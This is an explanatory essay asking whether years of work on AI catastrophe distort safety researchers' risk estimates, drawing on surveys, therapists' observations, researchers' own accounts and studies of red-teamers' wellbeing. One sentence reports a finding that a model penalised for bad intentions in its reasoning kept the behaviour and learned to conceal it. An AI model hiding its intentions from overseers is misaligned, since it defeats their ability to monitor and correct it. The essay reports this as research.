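# Does long work on AI catastrophe distort researchers' judgement of the risk?

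## Who the researchers are and what a distorted judgement of risk would be

AI safety researchers work to understand or reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through technical, strategic or policy research. Many took the job because they think AI might kill a large part of humanity or leave humans without control of their future, and they then spend years working out how that could happen. Some find this hard to live with. Some researchers, and some of their critics, also suspect that thinking about catastrophe all day leads researchers to consider it more likely than the evidence warrants. Others reply that specialists give high estimates of the risk because they know more, or that the stronger pressures on people in AI push their estimates down. The answer affects how much weight other people should give to the field's estimates.

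### The work and the people who do it

Much of the technical work looks like other computer science. *Loss of control*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the main branches. Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network for the parts that produce its behaviour. Evaluators put a model into a staged situation to see what it can do and what it tends to do. Others plant fake passwords and dummy files that set off an alarm if a model tries to access one. Some study small, contained systems that already show early signs of deception, to practise detecting it. People working on policy draft auditing standards, liability rules and protections for whistleblowers, or write scenarios of how fast AI might improve.

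Safety researchers who design tests to catch a misbehaving model routinely have to ask what a machine trying to escape human control would do first and whether anyone would notice. A bank's security engineer also plans for betrayal, but her scenarios end in lost money rather than catastrophe. The better safety researchers are at their job, the more convincing their scenarios are. If their work succeeds, nothing happens, and they learn very little about whether the fear was justified.

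The AI safety field is small. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people working half time make one full-time equivalent.) His estimate for 2022 was 400. He listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 others. For each, he looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, then made what he calls an intuitive guess of its staff numbers.

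That method misses people who do safety research at a university or company without calling it that, and those who do it only some of the time. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for past years, and estimated that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. 80,000 Hours also suspects the count is too low and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on loss of control.

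Taken at face value, the two totals mean that nearly two thirds of the 2025 posts did not exist three years earlier. Some of that increase only reflects a longer list of organisations, but even the 21% yearly growth that McAleese fitted to the technical side implies that more than two in five posts are under three years old. A survey of the field today that looks for the effects of long work on AI catastrophe will therefore include many people who have not done it for long.

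### What the numbers refer to

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. People in the field half-jokingly call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports an estimate of 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about the risks.

People who exchange estimates of AI risk often mean different events. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert on the institute's panel gave such an AI catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's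 prospects. Either kind of event can occur without the other. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but humanity could recover from it. If machines permanently held all power, that would be an existential loss even if everyone survived.

The best-known figure for existential risk comes from AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that their median probability for extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. A different random group of respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome arising from human inability to control AI, and their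 median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so wording or chance must explain at least part of the difference. When two groups differ on AI risk, they may have answered different questions, which should be checked before looking for other explanations.

### One change of mind, three explanations

A hypothetical researcher leaves a university machine-learning group for a safety organisation in 2022, when she puts existential risk from AI at 5%. Four years later, her estimate is 25%.

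Perhaps she learned. Learning is a change in judgement caused by evidence or arguments that deserve to change it. To justify moving from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), she needs evidence about 6.3 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that is not. A single dramatic result might be enough, or four modest ones, one a year, each about 1.6 times as likely in the world headed for catastrophe.

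Researchers can find real evidence that changes their judgement of the risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected. 80,000 Hours cites an OpenAI finding that when developers penalised a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning, the behaviour continued and the model became better at concealing its intentions. People can argue about how far such results point towards catastrophe, but a researcher who changed her estimate of the risk because of them was responding to real evidence. She also would not have known all of it beforehand. Severin Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many highly skilled machine-learning experts have had limited exposure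 to the core concepts of AI safety.

Her estimate may instead have risen through an exposure effect, which is a change in a person's judgement caused by working on the subject, apart from any evidence learned there. Suppose that nothing she read in four years justified more than a small change in her estimate. She has still gone over the same disaster several hundred times and eaten lunch with colleagues who say 30%, and her salary and much of her sense of purpose have come to depend on the danger being real. In that case, these influences gradually raised her estimate. To tell this apart from learning, one would have to give her the same papers and results in some other job, among other people, and see whether she still arrived at 25%.

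The researcher may also fall between these two cases, reading every report of a model that lied and hardly any about models that behaved well. Each report is true and deserves some weight. But if she forgets how the reports were selected, whatever part of the rise in her risk estimate comes from that mistake counts as an effect of exposure.

Selection is harder to see in one person, because a selection effect is a difference between groups that arises from who joins or stays. Suppose our researcher has nine colleagues who start on the same day, and all ten put the risk at 5%. Over four years their estimates scatter for no good reason: three people end at 25%, four stay at 5%, and three drop to 1%. The three at 1% lose interest and leave for ordinary software jobs, and so do two of those at 5%. The median among the original ten is still 5%, but among the five who remain, including our researcher,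 it is 25%. An interviewer who visits the office will hear from people who came in at 5% and now mostly say 25%. It will look as if working there raises people's estimates, but the median rose only because people with lower estimates left.

Selection also happens when people apply for safety jobs, because the applicants are the people who already worry about AI risk. This is enough to make researchers in the field more worried on average than people outside it, even if nobody changes their mind.

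Of the three causes, only exposure involves the work distorting a researcher's judgement. Selection doesn't change anyone's judgement. It makes the average view of the people in the field a poor guide to what a typical informed person would conclude, but it doesn't show that those people are wrong, since the ones who joined and stayed may be the ones who understood the problem. More than one cause can also affect the same person. If evidence moved the researcher from 5% to 12% and the lunches moved her the rest of the way, each accounts for about half the change, measured in odds.

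### Distress and distortion

People often claim both that this work hurts researchers and that it distorts their judgement, but the two claims need different evidence. Distress is how a researcher feels, while distortion is a gap between the probability she gives for catastrophe and the probability her evidence supports.

A researcher who correctly concludes that there is a one-in-four chance of catastrophe has good reason to sleep badly, and her insomnia is no argument against her estimate. Her colleague may sleep very well with a distorted estimate. He might put the risk too high, at 60%, because everyone he respects does, or too low, at 0.1%, because he would rather not think about it. Strain can also come from things unrelated to the risk, such as a run of short contracts.

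People in high-stakes work reported burnout and trouble switching off in a 2026 survey. This is evidence of distress. To show distortion, one would also have to show that the strain changes their estimates of the risk. It might, since exhausted people often reason badly. But a correlation between high estimates and high distress would not be enough to show this, because the high estimates may have caused the distress.

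Distortion is also much harder to detect. The usual check on a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about a quarter of the days for which she gives a 25% chance of rain. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is no series of outcomes to compare them with. If humanity survives to 2100, someone who gave a 25% chance of extinction by then and someone who gave 1% can both claim to have been reasonable.

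### What people can report about themselves

The obvious way to learn some of this is to ask the researchers. A researcher knows better than anyone whether she loses sleep over the risk, what probability of catastrophe she would give today, and roughly what she would have said four years ago, though people tend to misremember their past estimates.

Her account of why the number changed is much less reliable. If she says that the arguments persuaded her, she is reporting how it felt, and it would have felt much the same if her colleagues' confidence had mostly persuaded her. A researcher who says that the job has made her paranoid may also be wrong. She may have noticed something true, or she may be a careful person who has read about cognitive bias and applies it to herself. Nobody, including the researcher, can rerun her four years without the job to see what she would have believed.

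Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are also less reliable than they look. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of roughly a million depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw example odds for other rare events gave far lower estimates. Specialists' answers probably vary less, but a move from 5% to 25% is only a factor of five, so even a much smaller effect could produce it.

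### Why one survey cannot separate the causes

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Learning, exposure and selection would each produce such a gap. The survey team warn about selection when they compare the same two groups on a related question, noting that people may think a lot about a topic because it already worries them.

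The results also depend on who answers, and the response rate was 15%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought they took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted. The survey team found no sign of response bias large enough to change the results much. They had kept the invitation vague to limit such bias, but a vague invitation can't prevent people from dropping out once they see the questions.

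According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 and 2023 rounds each went to people who had published the year before, so by comparing them we can see how opinion in the profession moved, but we learn little about any one person.

A better method is to ask the same people twice, as Kestin and Soares did at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, gave a short talk. Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Before the talk, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure. That gap reflects selection, although their question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Afterwards the median was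 about 70%, and 29 people had raised their estimates while 6 had lowered them. A change in who was answering cannot explain the rise, because the same people answered both times.

The change could still reflect learning, the influence of a confident speaker in a room full of worried people, or a wish to give the answer that seemed expected. The attendees also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares read as a sign of genuine updating. That reading seems too generous, because a persuasive speaker can make people more confident without giving them good evidence. An hour's talk is also a poor proxy for years in a job.

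The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, so it can follow individuals for longer, but its experts were already experts when they joined. None of these surveys can separate the three causes. That would require recording people's estimates before they enter the field, continuing to survey those who leave, and finding a comparison group who see the same evidence without taking the job.

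## What researchers report about themselves

The most detailed recent figures on the strain of working on catastrophic risks come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg's team ran in 2026. Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, which publishes self-improvement tools, discussed the results with Rodriguez (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In her summary of the episode, Rodriguez puts the sample at about 80, though the number varied between 60 and 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Some worked on AI or other existential risks, others on animal welfare or on building up effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

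### Trouble switching off

Greenberg's team gave people a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

| Difficulty | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off or keeping boundaries around work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
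| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to work | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Burnout usually means exhaustion and loss of motivation from prolonged work stress, but respondents decided for themselves whether the word applied to them. About half (52%) said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few showed signs of a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Most could still do their jobs but found them hard to bear. One wrote that they almost never felt they had done enough for the day. Another had alternated between working frantically and procrastinating while burnt out.

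These percentages are probably too high. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum and told readers that the survey was about psychological challenges, so people with such challenges had more reason to answer. If those who can't switch off were twice as likely to take part as those who can, the true share would be about 52% instead of 68%. The burnout figure might instead be too low, since exhausted people may ignore questionnaires.

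The list probably raised the figures too. Although 22% chose fear of death, only about 9% mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words. About 13% brought up loneliness or relationship problems unprompted, less than half the share who chose either one from the list. With about 80 answers, chance can easily move a result by ten percentage points, so the four items between 54% and 60% can't be reliably ranked.

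One question was about how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, and the mildest answer available was that it hadn't been difficult at all. A couple of respondents objected that they had no way to say the work had made them feel better. Others wrote that their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, because doing even a little was easier to bear than waiting in dread. These people were already distressed before they started, and the work relieved some of that distress. A count of difficulties can't show whether the work leaves people better or worse off overall.

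Greenberg gave no separate figures for people who work on AI, so we don't know whether they feel worse than people who work on factory farming. His team didn't survey a comparison group in other jobs, although early-career academics report many of the same difficulties. They also didn't ask respondents how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so we can't check whether the most anxious or exhausted people give the highest risk estimates, let alone whether the strain caused those estimates.

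### Trying to get into the field

Some of the strain comes from the job market. A community organiser in Australia and New Zealand interviewed 35 people interested in technical or governance work on AI safety, for about an hour each. The organiser sorted their problems into 15 career barriers and two signs of poor mental health, then asked people to rate each in a survey. Of the 37 who responded, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to.

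Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The lack of well-paid local jobs had the highest average rating (3.11), followed by a lack of mentors (3.03) and confusion about how much training they would need (2.72). The mental health questions used a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Of the 36 people who said how often they felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career, 14 answered often or always, 12 sometimes, 7 rarely and 3 never. About 83% reported negative emotions at least sometimes.

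The organiser gave low confidence, self-doubt and fear of failure as examples of negative emotions. A person can have all three without thinking about catastrophe, and they are natural feelings for someone who wants a job in a field with few vacancies nearby. None of the 15 barriers concerned fear of catastrophe, though this is partly because the organiser was studying careers. More than half the respondents did not yet work in the field, so we can learn little from the results about the effects of working in it for years. The organiser also warned that they had no training in social science or statistics.

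On the Effective Altruism Forum, the organiser of an anonymous questionnaire invited people in AI development, research, policy and safety to answer questions about the emotional effects of "long-term engagement with AI technologies". The organiser promised to share a report but does not appear to have published any results. The questionnaire was about emotions, stress and mental health, and the organiser stated no plan to ask whether people's judgement had changed.

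### What therapists notice

Therapists can watch the same person change over time, which these surveys can't show. Before the podcast, Rodriguez spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, and she told Greenberg what they had noticed.

Many patients are elated at first, because they feel that they have learned something important that most people have missed and have a chance to do something about it. Rodriguez had felt this herself and compared the ideas to good science fiction. Greenberg thought the feeling was very common. He said that people like having special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world, and that it also gives them a purpose and a community. He added that the same attraction draws people to ideas in many other fields. This is a reason for caution about early enthusiasm, because people can enjoy an idea long before they find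 out whether it is true.

For some patients, the high gives way to what the therapists described as a chronic, low-grade state of emergency. They constantly watch for danger, compulsively check the news and social media, and feel that they can't slow down because so little time is left. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, someone who checks an alarming story is only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He was talking about anxiety, but the point also applies to judgement. A reminder may feel like new evidence, but it gives a researcher no reason to raise her risk estimate.

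Over the years, chronic stress may turn into burnout. Some patients alternate between working as hard as they can and collapsing. Others discover that the problem is harder than they thought and begin to feel that nothing they do matters. Many also feel cut off from friends and relatives who think they are alarmist or have joined a cult.

They can also lose friends within the field. Its members disagree about whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, and about whether a safety researcher should work at a company like OpenAI. Each side may think the other is helping to bring about a catastrophe, and some patients can no longer relate to people who used to be among their closest friends. People in such a group can lose friends if they change their minds.

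This sequence is plausible, but the evidence for it is second-hand and comes from very few therapists, who mostly meet people who are struggling. A researcher who had the early high and then settled into a contented career would have little reason to see a therapist.

In 2023, another psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety described six patterns, with a character sketch for each. Several involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

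- An engineer at a company that fights ageing decides that AGI will either kill everyone or stop ageing anyway. He quits his job and wonders whether to bother flossing his teeth.
- An anxious woman can't bear not knowing when AGI will arrive or whether anyone will be able to control it. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse.
- An interpretability researcher has made AI safety his whole identity and feels alone because his family is only mildly curious about it.
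- A student thinks about AI safety all the time, neglects everything else and burns out.
- A graduate with research experience believes that everyone in the field is cleverer than he is. After several rejections he takes a job elsewhere.
- A computer scientist finds the arguments for existential risk convincing, but many eminent colleagues don't, and she sometimes wonders whether she is overreacting.

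Only the interpretability researcher clearly has a job in AI safety. The others are distressed because they believe in the danger, or because they want to work on it and can't. Long work in the field therefore can't have caused most of the patterns.

The computer scientist is the only one of the six who is unsure how large the risk is, and she is under social pressure to lower her estimate. The psychotherapist attributed her doubts to that pressure. The doubts could also be reasonable, since disagreement among experts is some evidence that the arguments are weaker than they look.

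A reader with no connection to AI safety recognised all six of these problems and asked whether they were really specific to the field. The psychotherapist replied that they were not unique to it but were far more common among clients who worked in it than among other clients.

### Researchers on their own minds

Some people who have spent many years on AI risk say they are calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects AI to end the world unless something changes. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he gives three reasons why he has not gone mad. As a writer, he thinks a character going insane as doom approaches is a boring cliché. He thinks the end of the world is a story about humanity and that his own feelings are a small part of it. And he has simply decided to stay sane, which in practice means never telling himself that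 a breakdown would be the natural response.

Yudkowsky insists that none of this changes what he believes. He tries to keep factual questions entirely separate from the consequences of believing one answer or another, so he does not calm himself by deciding the danger is smaller. He also describes a mistake he made as a teenager, when he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He later reviewed what he had got wrong and changed his approach, but saw no point in making a public show of regret.

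Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the essay, replied that he had noticed himself "veering towards a certain kind of melodrama" about existential risk and that the advice to stop had helped him. Another reader warned that people can protect their peace of mind by treating unwelcome information with contempt. This objection is fair, because someone who never panics may still be ignoring good evidence, and Yudkowsky may not always follow his own rule about factual questions.

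Ozy Brennan found similar composure in interviews with people who expect superintelligent AI soon. Brennan would be upset to have only five years left to live, but the interviewees thought this reaction naive, because everyone dies eventually and a car accident or cancer could always have killed them sooner. One had no patience with despair and wanted to get on with a backlog of work. Some people, then, can expect a catastrophe without being in constant distress.

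A researcher who switched from technical work to policy during four years in AI safety was much more critical of their own thinking. At one point they had worked 80-hour weeks, telling themselves that the stakes justified it, and had gone so long without playing jazz piano that they forgot how. While they were presenting interpretability research at a workshop in Paris, someone in the audience asked what the point of it was, and they froze. They had been telling people for months that interpretability was worth working on, but had never asked what chain of events would lead to a catastrophe and which link their research might break. When they finally tried to work this out, they couldn't connect their research to preventing a catastrophe.

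One safety researcher reported spending months on technical work without thinking much about how a catastrophe would happen. They also said they had been repeatedly overconfident about strategy. Two years earlier they had argued publicly that evaluations of AI models might do more harm than good, and their organisation now carries out such evaluations under the European Union's AI Act. They attributed part of that change to the law, which gave evaluations some force. But they had changed strategy about a dozen times in all and concluded that they should have been less sure of each strategy.

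In *Have we already lost?* (2026), another member of the field asked whether catastrophe was now likely and beyond the field's control. The writer thought not, but had become more pessimistic since 2024. Many policy plans had failed, which the writer blamed partly on their own naivety. AI had also advanced faster than expected, and the writer thought the safety community had tied itself too closely to the AI company Anthropic. But practical methods for aligning AI (getting it to do what people intend) were working better than the writer had expected.

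Other people can check most of these reasons, which makes the change look more like learning than the effect of a gloomy job. Still, the writer chose which events to count and may have been influenced by the people around them. One reader pointed out that what the writer remembered as the whole field's plan was the plan of Constellation, one of its communities. People easily make that mistake when most of those they talk to agree.

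Long experience does not always make people more pessimistic. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, used to work on mathematical proofs that AI systems are safe, as part of a programme funded by the British government. In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained why his estimate of the chance of doom had fallen to 5%. Although he no longer expected the world to coordinate on the safe use of AI, he saw a possible defence in AI systems that recognise shared ideas of what is good and work together to protect them.

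One relative newcomer to AI safety at first became less worried with greater involvement, until a particular event reversed the trend. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the writer recalled being frightened by an essay of Yudkowsky's in 2022. As they read more and became more involved, they were drawn to a more moderate view, in which AI would disrupt the economy and put many people out of work. Deep down they doubted that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. The danger felt real to them for the first time after a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

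Others leave the field while they are still worried. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, Global News reported. In his letter, which VKTR's *A World in Peril* (2026) reprints, he praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. He was proud of his work, but he wrote that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He planned to write and to study poetry. If many researchers left for reasons like his, those who stayed would on average be less worried than those who had gone, so departures can lower the field's typical risk estimate as well as raise it.

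### Which reports concern judgement

Most of these reports concern mood and work. Burnout, guilt and loneliness can make a researcher miserable without changing her risk estimate. Imposter syndrome does involve a mistaken belief, but only about the researcher's own ability. Hopelessness is more relevant, because a hopeless researcher may think that catastrophe is almost certain. Greenberg told listeners that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. But his team combined hopelessness with depression in a single item, so the 29% who chose it do not necessarily think humanity is doomed.

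People who admit to poor judgement mostly say they misjudged themselves or their plans. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez admitted to "a bit of a saviour complex". She had felt she might be one of the few people who could affect whether humanity solves its biggest problems. On reflection, she thought her part was not enormous and a few extra hours of work would not save the world. Someone can exaggerate her own importance and still be right about the size of the danger.

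Elias Schmied's *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) offers one explanation for bad plans. People in high-stakes work often can't be sure whether they are helping or doing harm, so they need to think carefully. But according to Schmied, pushing oneself very hard leaves less time to reflect and encourages motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The former interpretability researcher's story fits this well, since they worked extremely long hours and didn't stop to ask what the research was for. It is only one case, though, and the main error was about the value of the work.

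*AI as a psychosocial singularity* claims more broadly that people's thinking becomes more distorted the closer they get to the centre of AI development and AI safety. The claim comes from an analogy with black holes, which bend the space around them. Even if it is true, the distortion could lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk. AI developers are near the centre too, and they have reasons to think the risk is small.

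Greenberg, Rodriguez, the therapists, Yudkowsky and the former interpretability researcher did not describe anyone whose job had pushed their risk estimate too high. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because people can't easily report an error they are still making. If a researcher's colleagues talk her into putting the risk at 40% when the evidence supports only 10%, she can describe the distortion only after she has corrected it, and by then she may have left the field. Clearer Thinking invited people who had left such work to take its survey, but Greenberg reported no separate results for them.

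## The view that the strain is ordinary work stress

Most of the difficulties in Greenberg's survey are also familiar to people in jobs unrelated to catastrophe. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter compared the survey's figures with some for early-career academics and thought they looked much alike. In both fields, ambitious young people work long hours, compete for status and often don't know where they will be working next year. The commenter accepted that the burden of working on existential risk probably explains some of the distress, but called this explanation "flattering". People may prefer to think that they suffer because their work is exceptionally important, rather than because the job market is bad. The explanation also suits employers, who could ease deadlines but can do little about the risk itself. The commenter's remark is a reason to distrust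 people's own accounts of their distress, but it isn't evidence about the cause, because a flattering explanation can still be true.

If the strain is ordinary work stress, we can infer little from it about anyone's judgement of AI risk. A safety researcher who lies awake because her grant runs out in March would do so even if AI were harmless. Similarly, we wouldn't assume that an exhausted chemistry postdoc overestimates the dangers of chemistry.

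### How academics compare

The commenter used a chatbot to find the academic figures, so they need checking against the original studies. In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The closest academic figure comes from a Nature poll of more than 7,600 postdocs, in which 51% had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. The postdocs look worse off, because a higher share said yes to a narrower question, which excluded people who wanted only to cut back or had other reasons to leave. However, they answered in June and July 2020, when universities were freezing recruitment because of the pandemic. Respondents to both surveys had also chosen to take part.

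The chatbot cited the same poll as finding anxiety symptoms in 39.3% of postdocs and depressive symptoms in 26.5%. Nature's editorial on the results includes neither figure. It reports that 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work, and another 26% wanted help but had not yet sought it.

The best figures for doctoral students come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which combined 16 studies with 23,469 students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. For anxiety, it combined nine studies and estimated 17%. In Greenberg's survey, 29% chose depression or hopelessness and 54% chose anxiety or worry from a list of difficulties. By contrast, most of the student depression studies used a questionnaire about nine symptoms over the past two weeks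 and counted only people who scored at least 10 out of 27. Someone can worry about her work every day and still score well below a clinical cut-off.

Since Greenberg found few signs of clinical disorders, doctoral students may be in worse mental health than his respondents. But Satinsky and colleagues warn that screening questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do. Results also depend heavily on who answers. In the studies they reviewed that used the nine-symptom questionnaire, the combined estimate for depression was 18%. Psychiatric News' *Feelings of Depression, Anxiety Common Among Graduate Students* describes a survey of 2,279 graduate students in which the same questionnaire found at least moderate symptoms in 39%. If two samples of students can differ by a factor of two, a gap of a few points between students and about 80 volunteers from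 high-stakes fields is very weak evidence that the groups differ.

The chatbot's other comparisons have similar problems. It compared the 32% in Greenberg's survey who reported loneliness with the 24% of doctoral researchers in a Berlin study who were severely or very severely lonely during the pandemic. It also compared trouble switching off with the share of doctoral students who ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns.

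The academic studies are more useful for what they suggest about causes. Satinsky and colleagues list problems that tended to accompany poor mental health in doctoral students, including uncertain career prospects, money worries, stress about productivity, self-doubt, isolation and poor work-life balance. Several of these are also common in Greenberg's survey, and doctoral students have them without expecting a catastrophe.

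### Short fellowships and repeated applications

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with academia. Academia pays badly and produces far more PhDs than permanent jobs, whereas AI safety is relatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the commenter argued, something else must be causing their distress, and existential risk is the obvious candidate.

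This is a good argument if AI safety jobs are secure, but the first commenter replied with figures suggesting that many are not. A common way into the field is a fellowship, a training placement that often lasts 9 to 12 weeks or three to five months. People who run fellowships expected them to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026. If every place lasted three months full-time, that would be about 560 full-time equivalents, or half of McAleese's estimate for the whole field in 2025.

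MATS, one of the programmes that train AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. Its co-director has said that many of those it rejects are proficient researchers without better options. According to the co-director, 63% of past participants applied for funding to continue as independent researchers for at least four months immediately after the programme, which made them "effectively self-employed". About three quarters of fellows now stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months. In 2024, fellows needed an outside grant to do so.

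MATS also followed up 18 people five months after their extensions ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs. Its interviews with hiring managers and funders in late 2025 point to the same shortage, since many organisations would hire only senior people who needed almost no supervision.

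These conditions resemble those of a postdoc, except that fellows have months between applications and postdocs usually have years. They also differ in that some fellowships pay well and about 80% of MATS alumni stay in AI safety. The commenter suspected that many of these alumni just move from one temporary position to another, but 18 people are too few to show this. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, only 21.5% had done more than one fellowship. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many people in the field have permanent jobs.

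Job insecurity is therefore a plausible cause of distress among newcomers, but it can't easily explain why someone with a permanent post and ten years' experience has trouble sleeping. Greenberg gave no separate results for such people, so we don't know how many of them sleep badly.

### What the subject might add

People who think the strain is special to AI safety point to grief, moral burden and isolation. The commenter who stressed the field's funding compared the effect of working on catastrophic risks to vicarious trauma, the harm that ambulance dispatchers and others can suffer from repeated contact with other people's disasters. Someone else wrote that the world's failure to deal with its biggest problems upset them more when they thought about AI than it ever had when they thought about poverty or animal welfare. They added that people trying to help with AI safety find very little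 support or understanding outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The writer who opened the discussion was distressed that the world seemed determined to build what safety researchers warn against.

Some of this has no obvious counterpart in academia. A doctoral student may be lonely, but her family probably doesn't think she has joined a cult, as a safety researcher's family might. A safety researcher may also feel that she is letting people die by taking a weekend off, which is a heavier worry than losing a thesis chapter to a failed experiment. Fear of death, which 22% of Greenberg's respondents chose, is also hard to blame on short contracts. Still, the evidence for a special burden is mostly people's own explanations of their distress, and the remark about flattery gives us reason to doubt those explanations.

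The two explanations also overlap. As another participant pointed out, people change careers and work very hard because they believe the stakes are enormous, and this produces both their achievements and their stress. A researcher who works 80 hours a week because she thinks humanity has five years left is suffering from overwork, but she wouldn't work those hours without her belief about AI. A study that compared only people with equal working hours would miss this effect.

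### People who test models for harmful output

If thinking about existential risk is what distresses researchers, people who do unpleasant AI work that doesn't involve that risk should be less distressed. Studies of red-teamers partly test this. Red-teamers try to make an AI model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the problem before the public finds it. Some look for catastrophic dangers, but those in the studies below mostly dealt with material such as hate speech, violence and sexual content.

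Two early results differ widely. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) cites earlier work in which 62.3% of raters said that labelling toxic text hurt their well-being more than labelling other text. Of the paper's own 209 raters, only 13 (6.2%) said that exposure to harmful language had affected them more than similar tasks without it. But raters could answer that they had seen no harmful language, and in two pilots with 120 people, all but 14 said so. If exposure was equally rare among the 209, only about 24 of them saw any, and the 13 would be more than half of that group.

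Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, although people with more hours of exposure slept worse. One red-teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk. Red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at getting a model to produce something vile. This is a form of moral injury, the distress of taking part in something against one's values. But when 14 workers reviewed a list of problems, moral injury was among the ones they agreed on least. The problems they agreed on most included symptoms from handling harmful material, poor career prospects, lack of appreciation and bad measures of productivity.

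Interviews in China suggest that management causes much of the strain. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most companies offered no formal psychological support. The testers were often students, interns or recent graduates, and in one government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. One tester's boss hinted that letting the defenders win would save trouble later.

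Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming carries a risk of its own because testers must act out a malicious role. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed signs of stress while giving electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. Safety researchers also spend time thinking like an adversary, so something similar could happen to them. But the evidence on red-teamers is mixed, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that those in an early Anthropic study felt positive about the work. As a precaution, Anthropic had warned participants about the material and encouraged them to attempt only what they felt able to handle, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

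The most direct measurements come from South Korea. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities, a group many Koreans look down on, to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to insult people like them. Their distress and negative mood rose sharply, while their self-esteem and positive mood hardly changed. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short.

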